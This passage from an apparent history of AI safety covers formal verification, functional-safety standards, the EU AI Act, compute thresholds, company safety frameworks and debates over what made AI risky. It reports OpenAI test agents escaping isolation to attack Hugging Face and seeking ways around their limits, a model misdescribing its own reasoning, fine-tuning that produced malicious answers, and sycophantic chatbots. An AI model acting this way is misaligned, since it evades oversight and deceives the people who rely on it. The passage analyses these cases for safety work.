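Language models might also help with maintenance. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a rule for judging whether a simulated self-driving car would stay safely in its lane. The rule disagreed with the outcome in 27 of 198 simulated runs. The researchers gave eight versions of commercial language models the rule, a grammar for writing rules, and pairs of similar situations in which one run had passed and the other had failed. All eight produced a revised rule that matched the outcome of every run.

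That perfect score came from the same 198 runs that had guided the revisions, so it was not a test on new runs. Human experts found some of the changes unjustified. One model changed a condition that a quantity be above 0 to require that it be between 0 and 8. Nothing in the car's stated operating conditions supported the upper limit, although it looks more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the new conditions were grounded, although its explanations got the top mark for clarity.

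Gaaloul and colleagues explain their method with an example in which a rule fits the data but is still strange. The rule passes any moving car less than 5 units from the vehicle in front. One run fails at 4.2 units and a similar run passes at 4.0, so the revision lowers the limit to 4.1. This fits both runs, but under the new rule, driving closer to another vehicle counts as safer. A person reading the rule can at least see this and object, as the pneumonia researchers did to the rule about asthma. Gaaloul and colleagues conclude that a grammar alone cannot guarantee safety.

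### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal asks for proof that a system will stay within its safety limits. David Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their group included Stuart Russell, Stephen Omohundro and Christian Szegedy, one of the discoverers of adversarial examples. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
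- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit. Other people can check the proof.

Consider an automatic braking system. The world model says that the brakes respond within half a second and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. The specification says that the car must never hit a stationary obstacle. For a car travelling at v metres per second, the stopping distance is at most

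0.5v + v² ÷ (2 × 5)

At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. If the program always keeps its speed low enough to stop within the distance it detects as clear, a verifier can prove that it meets the specification. The proof covers every speed and distance in the world model, including cases that no tester tried, whereas a held-out test can establish only an average error rate.

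ELEKTRA's rule-based safety check worked similarly, but only in the closed environment of a railway. Companies had published little research on extending such guarantees to modern AI. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were about interpreting networks' internal mechanisms and two about systems that are safe by design, for example through a formal proof.

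The main objection is that a proof covers only the world model it assumes. On ice, the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need 10 + 200 = 210 metres to stop. It would then crash even though the proof was valid. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that, for the most serious threats, nobody has a model of the physical world accurate enough to support a strong proof. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a mathematical model of what it could do in a human body. The specification may also be badly chosen, in which case the proof would guarantee that the system meets the wrong aim.

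Supporters reply that the world model does not have to be exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. The braking system's model could include any road surface from dry asphalt to ice. The system could also measure its grip and switch to a slower, simpler program when conditions leave the range that the proof covers. Supporters add that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so engineers can challenge them. Testing on held-out data relies on the assumption, often unstated, that future cases will resemble the test cases.

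This reply works for a car if engineers can list the road conditions and the sensors notice ice in time. But a car that always allowed for ice would need four times as much clear road at 20 metres per second. For an agent with internet access, a world model would have to cover other people's software, including flaws that nobody has discovered yet. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through such flaws, and a proof that assumed the isolation software worked would not have stopped them. A proof about the isolation software itself might have, and that software is a much smaller thing to verify than the agent.

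## How safety standards and law followed the technology

Engineers had rules for dangerous software long before anyone asked for proof that an AI system was safe. Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that keeps a hazard under control, such as a system that shuts down a reactor when the pressure rises. Its general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), assumes that people can write down what software must do before they build it. That assumption did not hold for learned systems. Later, general-purpose models did not fit the assumption that a product has an intended use, and agents did harm during testing, before anyone had sold or installed them.

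### Specify, then verify

Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, gives the example of software that is required to shut down a reactor when the pressure is too high. Engineers break this requirement down until they have named the pressure sensor, the input channel it uses and the valve that must close. They then test each module against its design, test the modules together, and finally test the whole system against the original requirement. If a test fails, they can trace the fault to a particular line of the specification.

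The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that acts only when needed may fail up to one time in ten at SIL 1, but must fail less than once in 10,000 times at SIL 4. Tables rate programming techniques for each level, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

The AI in these tables resembles the AI of the 1980s. IEC (2000) described a technique for predicting and correcting faults, in which engineers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. It also described the "safety bag", a separate computer that makes sure the main computer's actions are safe, whether or not they are correct. ELEKTRA's rule-based checker did this on Austrian railways.

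The standard's guidance against AI covered even systems whose rules engineers could check. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen explains that engineers may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they can justify it. But Lundteigen also writes that this edition does not permit AI, and gives reasons why a justification would be hard to write: the training data are only an implicit specification, nobody can review a trained network as they would ordinary code, and the network may behave unpredictably if the data were incomplete.

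Engineers can also gain confidence in software from a record of safe use. If a program fails with probability p each time it is needed, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 uses without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that p is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To be 99.9% confident that p is below one in 100,000, they need about 690,000 uses without a failure. IEC also required an unchanged specification, at least a year of service and a known pattern of use. A developer who replaces a model every few months would struggle to meet those conditions. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial.

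### When data replace the specification

The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addressed the problem in *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469. Its example is a car that must detect every pedestrian. Engineers can state that goal, but they can't list every kind of pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair, so in practice the training examples take the place of the list.

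Learned systems also make it difficult to test one safeguard at a time. In ordinary safety software, engineers try to give each hazard its own safeguard and keep the safeguards from interfering with one another. In a neural network, adding night-time photographs to the training data changes the same weights the network uses to recognise people in rain, so engineers would have to test it in both conditions again.

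TR 5469 sorts AI technology by how far existing standards can deal with it.

| Class | Do existing safety standards work? | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Apply them as they would to other software |
| II | Partly | Add further requirements, tests and safeguards |
| III | No | Nothing known in 2024 would reduce the risk enough |

One product can contain components from more than one class. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The risk also depends on what the network does. A network that controls braking needs far more scrutiny than one that engineers have isolated from the brakes.

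For Class II systems, the technical report recommends that developers check the test data against each hazard they have identified. The data should include the hazard, cover its reasonable variations and contain enough examples of each. Results should also stay stable when inputs vary slightly. This check is more demanding than measuring average accuracy, but it can't cover a hazard that nobody has identified.

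Ladkin points out that the document is guidance and imposes no requirements, although courts may treat it as evidence of good practice. He also thinks it describes too narrow a range of systems. It assumes a design in which an ordinary program consults a trained model and produces an output such as a prediction. NASA's experimental F-15 aircraft instead used a neural network to adjust the flight commands, so that a pilot could keep control after damage. Ladkin argues that the document's analysis does not automatically apply to such a controller.

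Safety standards still lag behind the technology. In 2022, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* reported that IEC 61508 had no usable information on AI and that none was planned for its revision. Two years later, TR 5469 listed IEC 61508's entry on AI as under review, and Lundteigen reports that work has begun to turn TR 5469, a technical report, into a formal standard. Railway engineers remain cautious. A 2026 draft amendment to their software standard, *Railway Applications*, proposes guidance on AI for uses that are not safety-critical.

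### Can the doctor check the advice?

When medical software gave bad advice, responsibility could lie with its designers, the people who supplied the medical knowledge or the doctor who followed the advice. In 2003, Fox and Thomson could find no court decision on the question. After taking legal advice, they concluded that a supplier would almost certainly owe a duty of care to patients as well as doctors, probably even if another company had written the program. They also concluded that disclaimers would offer little protection.

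One proposal set out four levels of risk, from programs that might recommend a dangerous drug to those that could not affect anyone's health. The effort spent on safety would depend on the level. This was a compromise, because very strict rules could discourage companies from making useful programs.

In 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals and must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. It now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation if only one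 option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

MYCIN would pass much of this test because of its WHY and HOW commands, though it is less clear that it would pass where a rule gave no medical reason. The FDA also doubts that professionals can properly review advice in an emergency, and many of MYCIN's cases were urgent.

The test is harder to apply to a language model. The model can cite a treatment guideline and list the facts about the patient that support its recommendation, and a doctor can check both. The FDA also asks developers to describe the software's logic, data and testing in plain language. Developers can describe how they trained a language model, but usually not why it recommended one drug over another for a particular patient. The model that added 36 and 59 by one method and described another might also reach a diagnosis differently from how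 it says it did. A doctor can therefore review an argument for the recommendation without knowing what produced it. That may be enough if the doctor can spot a bad argument, but not if the model's mistakes sound convincing.

The exemption also depends on what the maker intends the software to do. A model sold as a general assistant, without medical claims, may fall outside the device rules even though doctors ask it about their patients.

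### The EU AI Act and the model without a purpose

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, also relied on intended use. It banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and imposed few or no duties on most others. An annex listed the methods the law would cover, including machine learning, statistical approaches, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" such as expert systems.

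The final Act of 2024 replaced the list with a general definition of an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under the preamble, this includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge but excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. MYCIN would probably qualify because it combined rules to reach conclusions, while Outlook's 58 keyword patterns for spam probably would not.

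Sorting systems by use works for a program built to screen job applicants, but it works badly for a language model that customers may use to screen applicants, write poems or look for software flaws. As ChatGPT spread during the negotiations, legislators added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, these developers have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data.

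The law now has to distinguish a model from the system built around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found that the boundary was often unclear. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and design, and a system as the model plus other parts, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

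The distinction between a model and the service built on it can decide who is responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot, of producing obscene material, and blamed the parts they had added rather than the underlying model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the use of personal data in training, and OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy changed the service, while personal data may have remained in the model's weights.

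Computation is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, which almost certainly took a tiny fraction of that computation, and the model then gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to the examples.

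### The compute threshold

The Act places further duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a standard transformer, a rough estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, this gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion), or about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Its developer would have to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

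Critics object that computation is only a proxy for danger. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between computation and danger is uncertain and changes quickly. Better training methods can give a newer model the same abilities with less computation. Reasoning models also improve when they spend longer on an answer, and this extra computation does not count towards the training total.

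*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the measure as a first filter, because developers can estimate computation before training but may discover a model's abilities only afterwards. Heim and Koessler do not think it should determine which safeguards a model needs. The Act allows some judgement: the Commission can add a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not pose such risks. The threshold is therefore easier to defend as a reason to examine a model than as a measure of its danger.

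Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The requirements for high-risk uses were the core of the 2021 proposal. An amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

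The Act also leaves a gap for agents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Although developers of models with systemic risk must consider dangers that arise during development, the exemption is poorly suited to unreleased models that can harm other companies.

### Promises that companies can change

In its own safety framework, an AI company names a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a major cyberattack, and decides which safeguards it will need if a model develops that ability. Testing for abilities measures danger more directly than measuring training computation does, but it depends on the tests detecting the ability in time. The company also chooses the threshold, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy.

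These frameworks have affected companies' decisions. According to Axios (2026), when OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as having "Critical" cyber capabilities, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full capabilities. But companies have also weakened their promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work after the incidents of summer 2026.

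California has made such promises partly enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

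New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. California's law requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require an independent audit.

Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found audits from only 18 of the 391 employers they checked. Some of the others may have broken the law, but outsiders usually cannot tell, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered.

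## Which change mattered most: the competing answers

Each of these laws implies a view of what makes AI dangerous. Rules about intended use imply that the danger depends on the setting, while a compute threshold implies that it depends on the scale of a model's training. Researchers disagree along similar lines about which change mattered most. Some point to the move from writing programs to training them, some to general-purpose models or agents, and some to the institutions that use AI. Others doubt that the present boom is as new as it looks.

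### Training instead of writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares blame training itself in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe a modern AI system as "grown, not crafted" and argue that its makers can neither choose nor predict what it will want. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any person, and Lawfare quotes their conclusion that if anyone builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. Soares argued in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that people would not get a second try.

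Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, starts from the same fact but is more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he contrasts a language model with a video game, where a character says a line because a programmer put it there. He traces many of AI's risks to developers' inability to see why a model acts as it does. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027.

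The main difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares comes from Yudkowsky's earlier work. Collier points out in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of their book, that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to craft AI by hand and thought a system's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If superintelligence is deadly however people build it, the switch to training cannot be what made it so. Collier adds that training may even help, because today's leading models learn from human writing. When these models have harmed people, the motives have been familiar, as with chatbots that flatter users to keep them engaged.

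Collier's argument does not apply to Amodei's claim, which is about what developers can detect rather than what goals a system will have. But the pneumonia study suggests that Amodei should blame deep networks more than training in general, because researchers could see and correct the asthma error in the study's logistic regression, which was also a trained model.

### One model for many purposes

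Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the important change was that one pretrained model came to underlie many products and had abilities its developers had not planned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only general-purpose AI, which reflects a similar judgement about where the new risks lie. Dhar compares the change to electrification. In his account, AI was once an application and has become a commodity that other people use to build applications. He adds that existing law does not settle whether the maker of the model, the maker of the application or the user should be responsible for harm.

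A narrow system can also be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed the toxicity penalty in a model for designing medicines. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known nerve agents. Nobody made the molecules, and making them would have been much harder than listing them. The model could only design molecules, so its potential for misuse did not come from breadth. Pretraining mattered because it put many such dual-use skills into one product that anyone could direct in ordinary language.

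### Systems that pursue goals

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks the decisive step is from systems that answer questions to systems that pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would not pursue goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system could also check an AI agent's proposed actions by estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking it if the risk was too high.

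Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction. They treat reasoning models as more capable chatbots with similar risks, but think agents add new risks because agents have new "affordances", or things they can do. For instance, a misaligned model that can scan a network could more easily copy its own weights to another computer.

Competition could undermine Bengio's proposal. A company with a good question-answering system can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it what to do next and carry out the answer. Some company will probably do this, because customers will often pay more for finished work than for advice. Using the Scientist AI as a guard avoids this problem because companies can keep their agents, but the guard has to be very strict. If it allows any action with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, 1,000 such actions could together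 have nearly a 10% chance of causing harm (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095).

### The setting instead of the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat institutions as the most important factor. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adopt a new method and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by working on the model alone. A model that drafts a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a sales campaign from a fraud, so much of the defence has to come from email filters and other protections outside the model.

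One of their examples, which involved no advanced AI, is a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests, but in a hospital it missed about two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms.

A trading accident in 2012 supports them even more strongly, because it involved no machine learning. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, was an ordinary program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the accident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

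1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. They did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
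4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked.
5. On 1 August the eighth server received 212 orders with the flag set. It started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders.

In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million on these unintended trades.

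Staff had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. While engineers looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because the old Power Peg code was still on those servers and began processing orders too.

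The SEC found that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

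Regulation already existed and had not been enough. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls under the rule and approved them without considering that the router might malfunction. In October 2011 the firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million after test data from a weekend exercise stayed in use when live trading began. Its managers fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

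Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for harm that occurs before adoption. Cautious customers could not have slowed the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet sold them the research model involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that poor isolation and ignored alarms are institutional failures, as they were at Knight. But a simple limit on the router's orders would have held at Knight, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their limits, so the same institution would need much stronger controls for them.

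### A familiar boom

Senator sees the expert-systems boom of the 1980s repeating itself in several ways. Both booms depended on specialised hardware and a new way of capturing knowledge, and both led people to start from the technology and look for problems it could solve. Expert systems also disappointed because they did only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed illness saved a doctor little time, since doctors spend most of their day on other things. He cites an MIT project's estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

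Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the money disappears when the technology falls short, as it did with expert systems. In realism, people learn what the technology can do and use it as one component among others. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He hopes for realism but does not rule out the other two.

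This history is hard to use to play down the risks, because the parallels mostly concern business and research, while the differences Senator concedes are the ones that matter for safety. People cannot easily examine a language model's weights, and the scale is far larger. He puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at over $252 billion in 2024, roughly 85 times as much after inflation. He also warns that competition could lead companies to deploy large models before they understand the risks, with a serious loss of money or life. A commercial bust would not necessarily prevent such losses.

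### Five systems that separate the explanations

The causes are hard to separate in a 2026 agent because it is learned, general and able to act. Older systems had these properties in other combinations.

| System | Source of behaviour | Scope | Could it act unchecked? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN (1970s) | Written | Narrow | No | Bad advice on cases outside its scope |
| Knight's router (2012) | Written | Narrow | Yes, on stock exchanges | A loss of over $460 million |
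| AlphaGo (2016) | Learned | Narrow | Only on a Go board | A lost game |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Learned | General | No | False or harmful text |
| OpenAI's test agents (2026) | Learned | General | Yes, on the internet | A break-in at another company |

MYCIN and Knight's router were both narrow programs written by hand. The router could do far more damage because it was connected to a market and nobody had to approve its orders. The 2026 agents differed from GPT-3 in the same way, although they were also much more capable. In both pairs, the system that could act did more direct harm.

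AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a test case for the claims about learning and goals. It combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Nobody could fully explain its choices, and in the game it lost, its evaluation of its position was wrong for several moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues later trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a similar program stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Learning had left serious flaws that years of winning had not revealed, but the only harm they caused was lost games.

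AlphaGo also pursued a goal, with superhuman skill and without human approval for each move. Bengio's concern must therefore be about goals combined with the means to affect the world. Knight's router had the means but nothing like a goal of its own, which is why disconnecting it ended the problem.

Five systems cannot settle which change mattered most, and they leave out some combinations. A self-driving car, for example, is narrow, partly learned and able to act. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. The software, the car's freedom to act and the company's supervision all contributed to the accident, so supporters of each competing answer could cite it.

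### The six questions answered for each method

The table applies the questions from the start of this history to typical systems of each kind. There are exceptions in most cells.

| Method | What determined the behaviour? | Can its reasons be read? | Can its abilities be known before use? | How many uses depend on one system? | What could a hostile user get? | What can it do before a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
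| Expert systems | Specialists' rules | Yes, though often without the justification | Mostly, within a listed scope | Usually one | Very little | Give advice |
| Statistical learning | Past cases and chosen features | Often, in simple models | Average error on similar cases | Usually one | A way past a filter | Score or sort a case |
| Deep neural networks | Examples and learned features | Rarely | Average error, but not rare failures | Usually one task | Deliberate misclassification | Label an image or steer a machine |
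| General-purpose pretraining | Broad text, later training and the prompt | Only in part, with research tools | No, because nobody has a full list | Often thousands | Help with many kinds of harm | Write an answer |
| Reasoning models | The same, plus rewards for checked answers | Partly, if the written reasoning is faithful | Less well, as longer reasoning can add abilities | Often thousands | Help with harder tasks | Write a long solution |
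| Agents | The same, plus tools and what they return | Actions can be logged, but motives are uncertain | Only for the tasks and settings tested | Often thousands | A whole attack, or control of someone else's agent | Take hundreds of steps |

The answers changed at different times. Statistical learning changed who determined the behaviour, but the reasons for that behaviour became unclear mainly with deep networks. Pretraining most changed the answers about hidden abilities, shared use and misuse. Among AI systems, agents changed the last column most, although ordinary software, such as Knight's router, had already made the same change.

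Dhar observes that a new paradigm, or accepted way of working, can be worse than the old one in some respects. Consistency is one example: MYCIN gave the same advice whenever a doctor entered the same facts, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. A tester therefore learns less from one safe answer by a language model than from one by MYCIN.

Being readable did not make Knight's program any safer on the day of the loss, but it made the program much easier to investigate afterwards. The SEC could trace the loss to particular decisions in 2003, 2005 and 2012. METR and Redwood had records of the agents' messages and reasoning, but still could not trace the attack on Hugging Face to particular training runs.

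### What incident counts can show

One might hope to settle the dispute by counting accidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, gathers cases mainly from news reports. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, a rise of 56% in a year. Such a collection is good evidence that a kind of failure happens, and engineers can use it to look for failures they had not considered. It is poor evidence of how dangerous each use has become, because

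recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If use grows by half and the share recorded rises from 20% to 30%, the count more than doubles (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) even though the risk per use hasn't changed.

The AI Index also reports that the share of organisations using AI rose from 55% to 78% in 2024, an increase of 42%. Adjusting the rise in incidents for this growth leaves about 10% more incidents per organisation using AI. Even that is weak evidence of greater risk, because organisations may have used AI more heavily and journalists were paying it more attention.

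Some harms are recorded only because somebody searches for them, as Anthropic did in its old test runs. The new reporting duties in California and New York should reveal more cases, so the totals could rise while systems become safer. Incident counts also give equal weight to a chatbot's insult and an attack by hundreds of agents. There was no incident database in the 1980s, so a comparison with expert systems would mostly measure how well people kept records.

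### Whether the current paradigm will continue

The answers also matter for planning, because developers design safeguards for the systems they expect to build. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep advancing within the current paradigm, which they define broadly as more computation and data, learning and search methods that use them, and better algorithms. AlphaGo, GPT-3 and today's agents all fit this definition, whereas Dhar counts pretraining as a new paradigm.

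Shah and colleagues consider the objection that progress will stall before AI can cause severe harm. They reply that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, and that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If both trends lasted five years, developers would have the equivalent of roughly 185,000 times as much computation (4⁵ × 2^7.5). They think it plausible that these trends will continue to 2030, and cite a study that found enough electricity, chips and data for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. They concede that larger inputs might still stop producing meaningful gains.

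The other objection is that a new method will replace the current one. Shah and colleagues know of no rival that comes close, and point out that investors and engineers have committed themselves to the present approach. Their two examples of a possible replacement are a system that hardly learns, for which they cite a 1988 work on expert systems, and a computer emulation of a human mind. They admit that the rising cost of computation could push investors toward cheaper alternatives. Dhar, writing in 2023, was more confident that another paradigm would eventually replace the present one, though he did not know whether the new one would combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

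The two objections have different consequences for safety. If progress stops, the severe risks that DeepMind's plan addresses become less likely, so much of the plan becomes unnecessary. If another method takes over, Shah and colleagues expect that many of their safeguards would no longer be appropriate and that they would have to rethink the approach from the beginning. The risks could also change even if their assumption holds, since under their broad definition AlphaGo and agents with internet access belong to the same paradigm.
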